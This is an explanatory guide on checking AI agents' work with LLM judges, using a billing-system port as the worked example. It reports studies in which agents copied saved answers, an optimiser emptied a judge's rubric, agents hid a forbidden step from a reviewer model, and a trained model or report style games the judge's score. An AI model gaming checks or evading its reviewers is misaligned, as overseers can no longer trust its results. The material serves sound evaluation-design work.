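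Sometimes the judge can't reach a verdict because a file won't open or the session runs out of time. Gandalf leaves that criterion blank and retries only that one. Sauron marks it as unmet but flags that the evidence was missing. The billing team could combine the two by retrying once, then recording the criterion as undecided. An undecided criterion shouldn't count as a pass, but it also shouldn't go back to the worker as a failure, since the worker may have nothing to fix.

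If the judge leaves the same criterion undecided for 50 modules, the fault is probably in the criterion or in the judge's access to evidence. Having the judge grade a reference solution before the job starts can reveal some of these problems, as it did with the missing charts.

The rubric should also specify how to mark a criterion when its condition never arises. If none of the 14 differences changed a customer's bill, the report would have no affected customers to name, and one judge might mark that criterion as met and another as unmet. Under Sauron's instructions, the judge marks such a criterion as met, provided it has confirmed that there are no such cases.

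## Measuring how often the judge is wrong

Clear criteria and complete evidence reduce a judge's errors, but the billing team still has to find out how many remain. Suppose one criterion for the 2,000 modules is "Every comment describes what the code actually does". The judge marks it as met for 1,640 modules and unmet for 360. People have to read some of the modules to estimate how many of those verdicts are wrong.

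### Getting labels to compare with

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Someone draws a random sample, say 300 modules, ignoring the judge's verdicts.
2. Two engineers separately label each module as met or unmet. Neither sees the other's labels or the judge's.
3. They compare their labels. If they often disagree, the criterion is probably unclear, so they reword it and start again.
4. They settle the remaining disagreements by going back to the code.
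5. They compare the judge's verdicts with the settled labels, and count its errors on met and unmet criteria separately.

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a test of how well models apply rubrics. It has 2,458 items, each pairing one piece of an agent's work with one criterion. Hired annotators and an internal group both labelled every item. They had to flag ambiguous items rather than guess, and they couldn't count an agent's plan to do something as evidence that it had done it.

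The labelling took about 500 hours of skilled work, or 12 minutes per item. At that pace, 300 modules would take about 60 hours.

The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items. Whether that is good depends on how often they would have agreed by luck, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two engineers each mark 90% of modules as met, they would agree on 82% even if they labelled at random (0.9² + 0.1²), so 90% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.44. RuVerBench has nearly equal numbers of met and unmet criteria, so chance agreement is about 50%, and 90.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.81.

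### Why plain accuracy misleads

Suppose the engineers' settled labels compare with the judge's verdicts like this:

| | Judge marks as met | Judge marks as unmet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really met | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| Really unmet | 18 | 42 | 60 |

The judge is right on 270 of the 300 modules, an accuracy of 90%, but a judge that accepted every module would be right 80% of the time. Separate error rates for met and unmet criteria are more informative. This judge wrongly rejects 5% of the modules that meet their criteria (12 of 240) and wrongly accepts 30% of those that don't (18 of 60).

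Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (share of met criteria marked as met + share of unmet criteria marked as unmet) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy in this example is (95% + 70%) ÷ 2, or 82.5%. A judge that marks every criterion as met has a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the coding part of RuVerBench, which uses real data, 698 of 843 criteria are met, so that judge would have an accuracy of 82.8% but a balanced accuracy of still only 50%.

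Unlike the F1 score in the bankers' study, balanced accuracy doesn't change just because the workers improve and meet more criteria. But a judge that accepts too much can have the same balanced accuracy as one that rejects too much, so the team should record both error rates as well.

The false-accept rate is also the less certain of the two, because the sample has only 60 unmet criteria. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 43%, which means somewhere between 80 and 170 of the 2,000 modules have passed with misleading comments.

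If the engineers label equal numbers of passed and rejected modules to find more unmet criteria, they need to scale each group to its real size before calculating the false-accept rate. With this judge, a sample of 150 passed and 150 rejected modules would contain about 11 false accepts and 117 correct rejections. Without scaling, the false-accept rate would come out at 9%, which is far too low because rejections make up half the sample but only 18% of all modules. Scaling the groups to 1,640 passed and 360 rejected modules gives the correct rate of 30%.

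### How good judges are on long work

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges in April and May 2026. Their criteria included 1,615 for research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, and 843 for coding transcripts, which averaged about 49,400. Each score below is balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
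| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human groups, average | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges score close to the humans, but the comparison favours the humans. The final labels came from the same two groups being scored, hired annotators and an internal group, and where the groups agreed, their answer became the correct label. On coding transcripts, the hired annotators scored 94.8 and the internal group scored 86.2, which is below GPT-5.4's score.

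In research reports, judges did worst on criteria about reasoning and facts. In coding transcripts, they were weak at judging tool use and whether the project's rules were followed, because the evidence for these can be anywhere in a long record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.2 when judging the format of research reports but only 72.1 when judging tool use. A team that relies on a judge to check how workers used their tools should separately measure how often the judge is wrong about tool use.

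Peng and colleagues found two common patterns in the leading models' mistakes. One is accepting partial evidence. When a criterion required an agent to read a file before editing it, Gemini passed an agent that had created a file and then edited it without reading it, as though creating the file counted as reading it. The other is adding requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described the right safety filter because the report didn't call the filter "necessary".

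These scores probably overstate how well a judge would do with an ordinary rubric, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that were subjective, that combined several conditions or that lacked a fixed reference. Such flaws are common, as the previous section showed.

### Prompt wording and batch size

A judge's error rate depends on its setup as well as on the model. Peng and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to accept a criterion only with explicit and complete evidence. On coding transcripts, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2.

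Asking a judge for verdicts on several criteria in one call had little effect on accuracy for research reports. With four criteria per call, the scores of six models changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. Accuracy fell much more on coding transcripts, where GLM-5.1 lost 4.9 points with two criteria per call and 35.4 with five, and Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points with only two.

That seems to conflict with the banking study, where Gandalf handled 16 criteria per session well. But Gandalf could open files as it needed them and work over many steps, whereas the judges in RuVerBench got the whole transcript at once and had to return every verdict in a single reply. The tests of wording and batch size also used only a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding criteria, most of which were met, so small differences are weak evidence. The billing team can find a batch size that suits its judge by trying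 two or three on the labelled sample.

### A judge can be consistently wrong

A judge's repeatability is how often it gives the same verdict when it grades the same work again, and its validity is how often its verdict is right. Repeatability is much easier to measure because it requires no labels, but it is weak evidence of validity. In Im's customer-service study, the judge that repeated its verdicts 98% of the time passed nearly all the forbidden writes.

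Low repeatability is still a problem, particularly for scores on a scale. Ye and Benton had Claude Opus 4.1 grade the same short story several times and found a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. If a judge that noisy grades two migration reports once each and gives them 85 and 81, the difference could easily be chance. Averaging four gradings of each report would halve the noise, but it wouldn't remove a consistent bias, such as always giving longer reports five extra points.

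Majority voting does the same for yes-or-no verdicts. If a judge has probability p of being right on a criterion each time it is asked, and the calls are independent, the chance that the majority of three votes is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

| Chance that one vote is right | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 94% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% |

Majority voting makes a judge more accurate on criteria it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. Both effects appeared in RuVerBench. On coding transcripts, five votes raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points and that of Kimi K2.6 by 3.0, and further votes added almost nothing. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On the criteria it usually got wrong, about a fifth of the total, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the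 time.

Three votes are a reasonable choice if the judge's verdicts often change, but if they rarely do, the team would do better to spend the money on more human labels.

### Mistakes that judges share

Using different models as judges should help more than asking one model repeatedly, but only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that agents' errors will be correlated because the agents share weights, training processes and data. Im's results are consistent with this. Of the 11 forbidden writes, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini let through 10 and its GPT-4.1 let through 9, so both let through at least eight of the same ones.

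The evidence is more encouraging for models from different developers. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found an average overlap of 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. They call this surprisingly low and conclude that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the criterion is.

However, their errors don't look independent. If two judges each got 8% of verdicts wrong at random, both would be wrong on only about 4% of the items that either got wrong. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap that way, 16.1% is about four times the chance level. Some criteria probably cause errors in several models at once, though a few wrong human labels would have the same effect. The billing team can measure the overlap on its 300 labelled modules by running a second judge and counting the false accepts that both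 make.

A judge may also favour work from its own model or a closely related one. A higher pass rate for that work doesn't prove bias, because the work may be better. If some workers run on Claude and others on GPT, the team should compare the judge's false-accept rate on unmet criteria and its false-reject rate on met criteria between the two groups. A judge that wrongly accepts 30% of the unmet criteria in Claude's modules and 15% in GPT's is more lenient towards Claude, regardless of which model writes better code.

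RuVerBench gives some reason to check whether judges favour work from models like themselves. Its coding transcripts came from four models, and the ranking of the judges changed somewhat depending on which model produced the transcript. The correlations between rankings ranged from 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. This shows that a judge's accuracy depends partly on which model's work it grades, but not that judges have this bias.

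### When experts disagree too

For some decisions, unlike those discussed so far, two careful people can't settle which verdict is right. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of safety experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked each preference against the scores of researchers who hadn't taken part in the same discussion.

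Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, compared with 50% expected by chance. After them, agreement across all the revised scores was 49%, and it reached 68% only among judgments that researchers had marked as "strong" confidence. The benchmark keeps only those judgments, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points, which leaves 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that an expert would match the label on 77% of these pairs.

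The best of the 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others were close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. Still, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance here even though they were among the best models on general tests of agents.

Two biases explain part of the failure. Swapping the order of the proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 matched the label on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, but its overall score implies that it did so on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question.

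*TASTE* doesn't show that models can't judge research at all, because its labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers also had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussions. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

### When agents can measure their progress

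Agents did far better on safety research when they could measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten kinds of failure in small models, such as deception, flattery and leaking private information. All ten already had public benchmarks.

Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring. It then used the score, and those of the other agents, to choose its next method. The score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

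gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking. For all ten failures, these methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

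The researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any scores, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each failure. So the result is better evidence that easy, repeated measurement helps than that the agents had better ideas.

Measurable tasks still need accurate checks. Chen and colleagues used some benchmarks with language-model judges, which they validated first. They also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method so that random variation in the scoring might raise its score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the model that reviewed their code. That reviewer was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things the agents did.

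In the billing port, a judge can reasonably decide whether the report names every affected customer, but it shouldn't choose between two designs for the next billing system on its own. The team could try both designs on a few modules, measure speed, cost and failed tests, and leave the rest of the decision to people.

### When to measure again

The team needs new error rates whenever something that affects them changes:

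- **A new judge.** This includes a new version of the same model, a new prompt or a different batch size. The engineers' labels are still valid, so the team only has to run the new judge on the same 300 modules.
- **A new worker model.** Its mistakes may be ones that the judge is worse at finding. The old labels describe the old model's work, so the engineers have to label a fresh sample.
- **A new kind of task.** GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts in RuVerBench and lenient on research reports, so its error rates on modules say little about its error rates on the migration report. This also requires new labels.

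Training a worker on the judge's scores counts as changing the worker, even if the model's name stays the same. In one of Ye and Benton's experiments, a weak judge's scores agreed less and less as training went on with those of a stronger model standing in for an expert.

If the team uses the labelled modules to improve the judge's prompt, it needs a second labelled set to measure how often the judge is still wrong. Otherwise it may choose a prompt that happens to suit those 300 modules and underestimate the errors on the other 1,700.

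## Combining the checks into one decision

The tests accept 1,432 of the 2,000 modules in the billing port, and 60 of those are wrong. A judge can look for faults the tests missed, but then some modules will pass one check and fail the other, so the merging program needs a rule that turns several verdicts into one decision.

### The order of the checks

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives such a rule for a system that rewrites agents' instructions. Adapted to the billing port, it has three steps:

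1. The deterministic checks run. If the module doesn't compile, fails a test or changes another worker's file, it goes back to the worker and the judge never grades it.
2. The judge grades the module against its rubric. If the judge rejects it, it also goes back.
3. The program merges the module into a trial copy of the system, does a month-end run and compares customers' balances with the old system's. If the result is worse than before, the program takes the module out again.

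Let D(y) be 1 if module y passes every deterministic check and 0 if it doesn't, let J(y) be the same for the judge, and let R(S) be the share of balances that match when system S runs. The program merges y only if

D(y) × J(y) = 1

and keeps it only if

R(S with y) ≥ R(S)

The first condition includes the veto rule, because the product is 0 whenever D(y) is 0, whatever the judge's verdict. A rejection by the judge also blocks the module, but a stronger judge or a person can overturn it. A deterministic rejection stands until someone corrects the module or the check.

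The second condition can miss new errors, because a module that fixes ten balances and breaks ten others leaves R unchanged. The program should compare the lists of matching customers as well as the totals.

This order also saves money. In one of Wahi's runs, the mechanical checks cost almost nothing, the models that proposed and graded a change used about 15,000 tokens, and rerunning the 100 test cases used about 45 million. In the port, running the tests first means the judge has 568 fewer modules to grade.

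After any repair, all the checks have to run again. In the billing port, a worker that renames a function to satisfy the judge can break a test that passed earlier. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, gives the example of a purchasing agent with a spending limit. One check corrects a wrong unit cost, which changes how much the agent orders and what the order is worth. If the spending check ran before the correction, it approved a different order from the one the agent will place. Besanson also combined two automatic repairs, one that corrects the cost and one that shrinks the order to fit the budget. Which repair ran first changed the outcome in 86 of 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets.

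### What the judge adds after the tests

Suppose the judge passes 20% of wrong modules and rejects 5% of right ones. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it passes 12 of the 60 wrong modules that the tests accepted and rejects about 69 of the 1,372 right ones.

But the judge may tend to miss the same faults as the tests. If it passes 70% of the 60 wrong modules that the tests missed, 42 remain. The same judge could pass only 120 of all 600 wrong modules (20%), made up of those 42 and 78 of the 540 that the tests caught. A team that measures its judge on all wrong modules would then expect only 12 errors to remain (20% of 60). It needs to measure the judge on modules that have passed the tests.

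In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but 55 were wrong according to stronger tests and a later review of the labels. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests, but they still accepted between 45% and 78% of the wrong changes, depending on the model and its effort setting. Across all 810 reviews, they accepted 59% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the right ones.

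Those figures may understate how well the reviewers did, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required what the stronger test checked. Claude Opus 5.5 did better with more effort, accepting 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort.

| Checks | Right modules accepted | Wrong modules accepted | Share of accepted modules that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
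| Tests alone | 1,372 | 60 | 4.2% |
| Tests and judge, independent errors | 1,303 | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tests and judge, shared errors | 1,303 | 42 | 3.1% |
| Tests and judge, with the average rates from Shen and colleagues | 1,254 | 35 | 2.7% |

In the last row, the judge stops 25 wrong modules and 118 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a wrong module costs once customers get their bills.

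Adding more judges of the same kind helps less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) explains why. Each wrong answer has its own chance α of getting past a judge. The share of wrong answers that get past k judges is the average of αᵏ, which is larger than (the average of α)ᵏ unless every wrong answer has the same chance. The wrong answers that get past the first judge are mostly the ones that judges find hard to catch, so the second judge catches a smaller share of them.

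In Han's worked example, half the answers are right before judging, a judge passes 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the verdicts were independent, 0.2% of the answers accepted after five judges would be wrong, but with the correlation the figure is 4.7%. These are calculations, not measurements of real judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar effect in a real panel, where nine models supplied about as much information as two independent ones would.

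To see the extreme case in the billing port, suppose the judge always misses the fault in 10 of the 60 wrong modules and passes 4% of the other 50. With one judge, 12 wrong modules get through. A second judge reduces that to 10, and adding more can't reduce it below 10. But if each judge independently rejects 5% of right modules, the second judge rejects another 65 of them. Han recommends checks that differ in kind, such as another developer's model or a different source of evidence. The trial month-end run is such a check because it doesn't depend on anyone reading the code.

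### A veto or a weighted sum

Anthropic lists three ways to combine graders: add up weighted scores and set a threshold, require every grader to pass, or mix the two.

Suppose the port used a weighted sum, with 0.5 for the tests, 0.3 for the judge and 0.2 for speed, and a threshold of 0.7. A module that fails the tests can't be admitted because it can score at most 0.5, but one that the judge rejects can still reach 0.7 and be admitted. According to Besanson, if a failed check scores 0, a weighted sum can admit work that failed it exactly when the threshold is no higher than the sum of the other weights. The port's threshold would therefore have to be above 0.8 to give all three checks a veto.

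Partial credit weakens even that protection. A module that earns points for the share of tests it passes can get 10 of 500 invoices wrong and still score 0.99 overall. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of financial spreadsheets, a spreadsheet with a wrong final figure loses only 10.36% of the total score for that error, although no criterion has a larger weight.

Training on a weighted sum can teach a model to make this trade. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a small model was trained to answer medical questions using a weighted list of criteria. Its score on criteria of that kind rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It learned to add easy advice that earned points, sometimes burying the instruction to call an ambulance. When the researchers grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer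 met all of them, the score on the physicians' criteria ended at 34.9, still well below the untrained model's. A version with rewritten groups did about as well with partial credit as without it, so the benefit may come from judging related criteria together rather than from requiring an answer to meet them all.

A veto is right for requirements that nothing else can make up for. For example, code that charges customers the wrong tax is unacceptable however readable it is. Once several versions have passed all the vetoes, a weighted sum is the right way to choose among them, such as when one is faster and another is easier to read.

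Many tasks need both a veto and a weighted score. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent that programs a cutting machine gets 0 if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, and otherwise gets a score for how closely the part matches the design. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets a score to 0 if the work fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. The migration report could be scored the same way, with a veto for figures that don't match the test results and a weighted score for how clearly it explains them.

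### PROCTOR, a system with separated roles

Wahi's field study describes PROCTOR, a system that improves the written instructions of other AI agents, which review contracts, check legal compliance and rate code quality. PROCTOR runs an agent on a set of test cases, has models rewrite the agent's instructions, and keeps a rewrite if the pass rate doesn't fall. Wahi used ten test sets of 9 to 100 cases each over several months in 2026.

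PROCTOR divides the work so that no part of it can both propose a change and apply it:

- The **orchestrator** runs the evaluations and the mechanical checks, and is the only one that can change the instructions.
- The **critic** explains why cases failed, but may not suggest new wording.
- The **optimiser** drafts an edit from the critic's explanation, but can't run or apply it.
- The **teacher** is a judge that grades the edit against a rubric, for example on whether a new rule is general or only fits one test case.

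The critic, optimiser and teacher have no tools, so they can't look for answers in files. Similarly, in the billing port, workers write modules, the judge grades them and only the merging program can merge them.

Wahi lists eleven ways in which scores misled the system, some of them in earlier versions without these protections. An early prototype was improving a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge then stopped giving scores. The program that read the judge's replies filled in a 3 for every missing score. A 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system chose the placeholder. PROCTOR now checks that edited instructions still ask for output in the agreed format. Treating a missing score as a failure would be a simpler fix.

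In another early version, agents found saved results from previous runs, which contained the expected answers, and copied them. They scored 100% on a set of 47 contract cases, but 68.1% without the saved results. The agents also had no file tools in the second run, so losing the answers may not explain the whole drop. But the same thing happened on six test sets, where scores without the saved results ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

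The third failure came from a wrong label. A program converted human reviewers' feedback into labels by looking for a particular piece of text, and marked a clause as compliant when it didn't find that text. One agreement lacked legally required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported this, but the evaluation counted the report as a false alarm, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The veto rule does not help here, because a deterministic comparison with a wrong label gives the wrong verdict every time.

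### Six attempts to improve the judge

The code-quality judge gave scores that were too high. It gave 4 out of 5 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive. Wahi revised the judge's instructions over five more rounds and compared its scores with reference scores for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact matches (of 54) | Average error |
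|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 24 | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum score for code with memory leaks | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum score for a similar fault in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last round helped. Wahi's explanation is that a judge that writes the score first then generates reasons to fit it. But the last round improved on the original rubric by only three of the 54 directories. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54, and a model tuned to imitate them had scored the other 39.

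Other research is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally did worse on easy comparisons when they gave no reasons, but on hard ones a few of the best models did as well or slightly better without them. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) got closer agreement with people by asking for the score first. The billing team can test its judge with both orders on the 300 labelled modules and keep the one that produces fewer errors.

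The calibration also shows how far a judge's accuracy can fall outside the cases used to tune it. One version of Wahi's judge matched 80% of the scores in the 15 tuning directories, but 51.9% across all 54. If the 15 are among the 54, it matched about 41% of the rest.

### Thirteen rejections

PROCTOR went through roughly 50 rounds of editing, and Wahi counts 13 cases in which its gates stopped or reversed a change:

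| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| The new text told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| The edit added too many examples | 2 |
| The edit replaced the rubric with a placeholder | 1 |
| The agent passed a case that no honest agent can pass | 1 |

The six reversed edits are the best evidence for measuring the result. Each had passed the mechanical checks and the teacher's review, but one cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

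The rest of the list is weaker. The placeholder is the empty rubric from the early prototype, and Wahi writes elsewhere that only a human audit caught it. The two edits with too many examples followed the optimiser's instructions, which allowed three examples per edit, but the mechanical check allowed only one. The mechanical checks ran before the teacher, so nobody knows how often the teacher would have approved what they blocked. Wahi also didn't run PROCTOR without the gates for comparison.

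*Local-First RSI* (Wang and Kong, 2026) reports a more direct comparison, run on a laptop with small models. One model proposed changes to a prompt for condensing text, and either a deterministic score or a judge with 32 billion parameters decided which to keep. In each of three trials, the researchers mixed one real improvement with several decoys, such as a prompt that produced output flattering to the judge. The deterministic score kept the real improvement every time and none of the 11 decoys. The judge kept 8 decoys and never the real improvement. But the researchers wrote the decoys to fool a judge and defined a real improvement by the same kind of score, which gave the deterministic score a large advantage.

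Wahi's study has one author, uses models from a single family and mostly reports single runs on small test sets. The systems are private, so nobody else can repeat the work. The study provides good evidence that these failures happen, but little evidence of how common they are or how many bad changes the gates missed.

### Frozen holdouts and canary cases

PROCTOR has two further protections, which guard against a misleading score and don't judge individual changes.

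A frozen holdout is a set of test cases that the system sets aside once, at the start, and never uses to guide its changes. In PROCTOR, the models that propose and grade edits receive nothing from the holdout, and the orchestrator receives only its overall pass rate. If the pass rate rises on the other cases but not on the holdout, the new instructions may contain answers to particular cases instead of general rules.

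On Wahi's largest test set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 percentage points on the 81 cases used for improvement and by 10.5 points on the 19 held out. The second gain amounts to only two cases, though Wahi considers the similarity unlikely to be a coincidence. Most of the other holdouts had four to eight cases, and the smallest test sets had no holdout.

The billing port is large enough for a better one. If the orchestrator revises the workers' instructions as modules fail, the team could pick 200 modules at random and keep their failures out of the revisions. Suppose first attempts then pass 80% of the time on the other 1,800 modules but still 70% of the time on those 200. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the 10-point gap would be a clear warning.

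Wahi discovered canary cases by accident. One of the 47 contract cases expected the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract gives that answer, so the agents that passed all 47 cases must have seen the answers. Wahi now recommends planting such a case in every test set, so a perfect score triggers an investigation.

In the billing port, the team could add a hidden invoice for $100 with 8% tax and an expected total of $109.13. A correct module returns $108.00 and fails the test. The false total should be one that no ordinary bug would produce. $109.00 would be a bad choice because a module that used a 9% tax rate would return it. The merging program also has to count canaries like this one separately from the other tests, or the veto rule would reject every correct module.

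Canaries need testing too. When Zhong and colleagues built their impossible tasks, they ran each altered test on the original solution and on unchanged code, both of which should fail. They removed 8.8% of the tests with one changed answer and 3.4% of the contradictory ones. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) later dropped 54 of the 348 one-change tasks and 66 of the 348 contradictory tasks in the same collection because their altered test files were broken in other ways. Some wouldn't compile. No answer can pass a canary like that, so it may never raise an alarm. To check for this, the billing team can write a module that deliberately looks up the expected totals and confirm that it passes the canary.

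Wahi hasn't seen an agent recognise a canary and fail it on purpose, but a failed canary is still not proof of honesty.

### When a veto blocks good work

The obvious objection to the veto rule is that a program can be wrong, and no argument can change its result. The tests reject 28 correct modules, and the judge would pass about 27 of them, so ignoring the judge's verdict seems wasteful.

But the tests also reject 540 wrong modules, and a judge that passes 20% of wrong modules would pass 108 of them. If the judge could overrule the tests, the project would gain 27 good modules and 108 bad ones. Overruling would make sense only if most rejections were mistakes, and in that case the team should repair the tests.

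A test should get a veto only after it has accepted a reference solution and caught a deliberate error, because some tests reject correct work. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), models wrote tests to close loopholes in coding tasks, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected a solution known to be correct. *Permission Denied* (2026) applies the same idea to security rules by replaying each task's known solution under the strictest rules. If that solution fails, the researchers look for another that obeys the rules, because some rules forbid a step that the task needs.

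Well-chosen vetoes don't have to lower the success rate. Im's model-based gates rejected valid customer requests after losing the evidence for them, but the gates in *NOMOS* (2026) are code compiled from the written policy. On airline tasks from the same benchmark, these gates raised the success rate, because an agent blocked from making a forbidden booking change often found a permitted one. On retail tasks, they lowered it slightly. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), one rule about which bookings an agent may cancel produced most of the improvement, so a few accurate vetoes may help more than many unreliable ones.

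A language-model judge can reject more good work than automatic checks do. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran automatic checks on code changes, then sent those the checks couldn't decide to a language-model judge. On 121 changes written by GPT-5.4, the combination rejected 76% of the defective changes but also 66% of the acceptable ones. The judge made most of the wrongful rejections.

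Sending correct work back for revision can also break it. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) examined 406 fixes that models proposed for programs that were already correct. With the fixes applied, 17.5% of the programs failed their tests or didn't run. At that rate, about 12 of the 69 correct modules the judge rejects would come back broken. The merging program should keep the earlier version of every module so it can restore any that was correct.

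### Which disagreements should go to a person

If the judge graded all 2,000 modules and its errors were independent of the tests' errors, the judge and the tests would disagree about 252 modules. A person doesn't need to read all 252.

**The tests fail the module and the judge passes it.** About 135 modules fall in this group, and four-fifths of them are wrong. The module is still rejected. A person should review a test if it rejects many modules for the same reason or if a worker reports that it contradicts the task description. If the test is wrong, the person corrects it and reruns it on every module it affected, because waiving it for one module would leave the fault in place for the others.

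**The module passes the tests, but the judge rejects it.** About 117 modules fall into this group, and 69 of them are right. The judge should name an input on which the module goes wrong, so that a program can run the old and new modules on that input. In the study by Shen and colleagues, most rejections of wrong changes named the actual defect, so judges can often do this. If the outputs differ, the module goes back with a new test, and if they match, the objection fails.

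Some objections, such as a claim that a comment is misleading, have no such test. A stronger judge can handle many of these. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cheap judge and GPT-6 disagreed on 69 items in one benchmark, and human reviewers sided with GPT-6 on 57 and with the cheap judge on one. On a second benchmark, they sided with GPT-6 on 17 items and with the cheap judge on 5, with 7 undecided, so the stronger judge isn't always right.

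When two good judges still disagree, a person should decide, and should look at the criterion before the module. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with each other most on texts that people also disagree about. If the criterion is unclear, rewording it once can settle the verdict on hundreds of modules.

**If a module passes a canary, or the balances get worse after every check has passed,** the case always goes to a person, however few such cases there are. Passing a canary may mean that answers have leaked to the whole team, and worse balances mean that the tests and the judge have both missed something.

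## Using the checks as training rewards for a team

Suppose the company has more systems to port and trains its own worker model on the verdicts from the billing port. A false accept then lets a bad migration report through and also teaches the model to write more reports like it.

The damage depends on how hard the company trains. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

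new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

A smaller β lets training change the model more. Suppose the model writes three kinds of migration report, and one report in a hundred contains a trick that earns full marks from the judge:

| Kind of report | Judge's score | Before training | Light training (β = 0.1) | Heavy training (β = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and clear | 0.8 | 20% | 64% | 27% |
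| Honest but poor | 0.5 | 79% | 13% | 0.3% |
| Tricks the judge | 1.0 | 1% | 24% | 73% |
| **Judge's average score** | | **0.57** | **0.81** | **0.95** |

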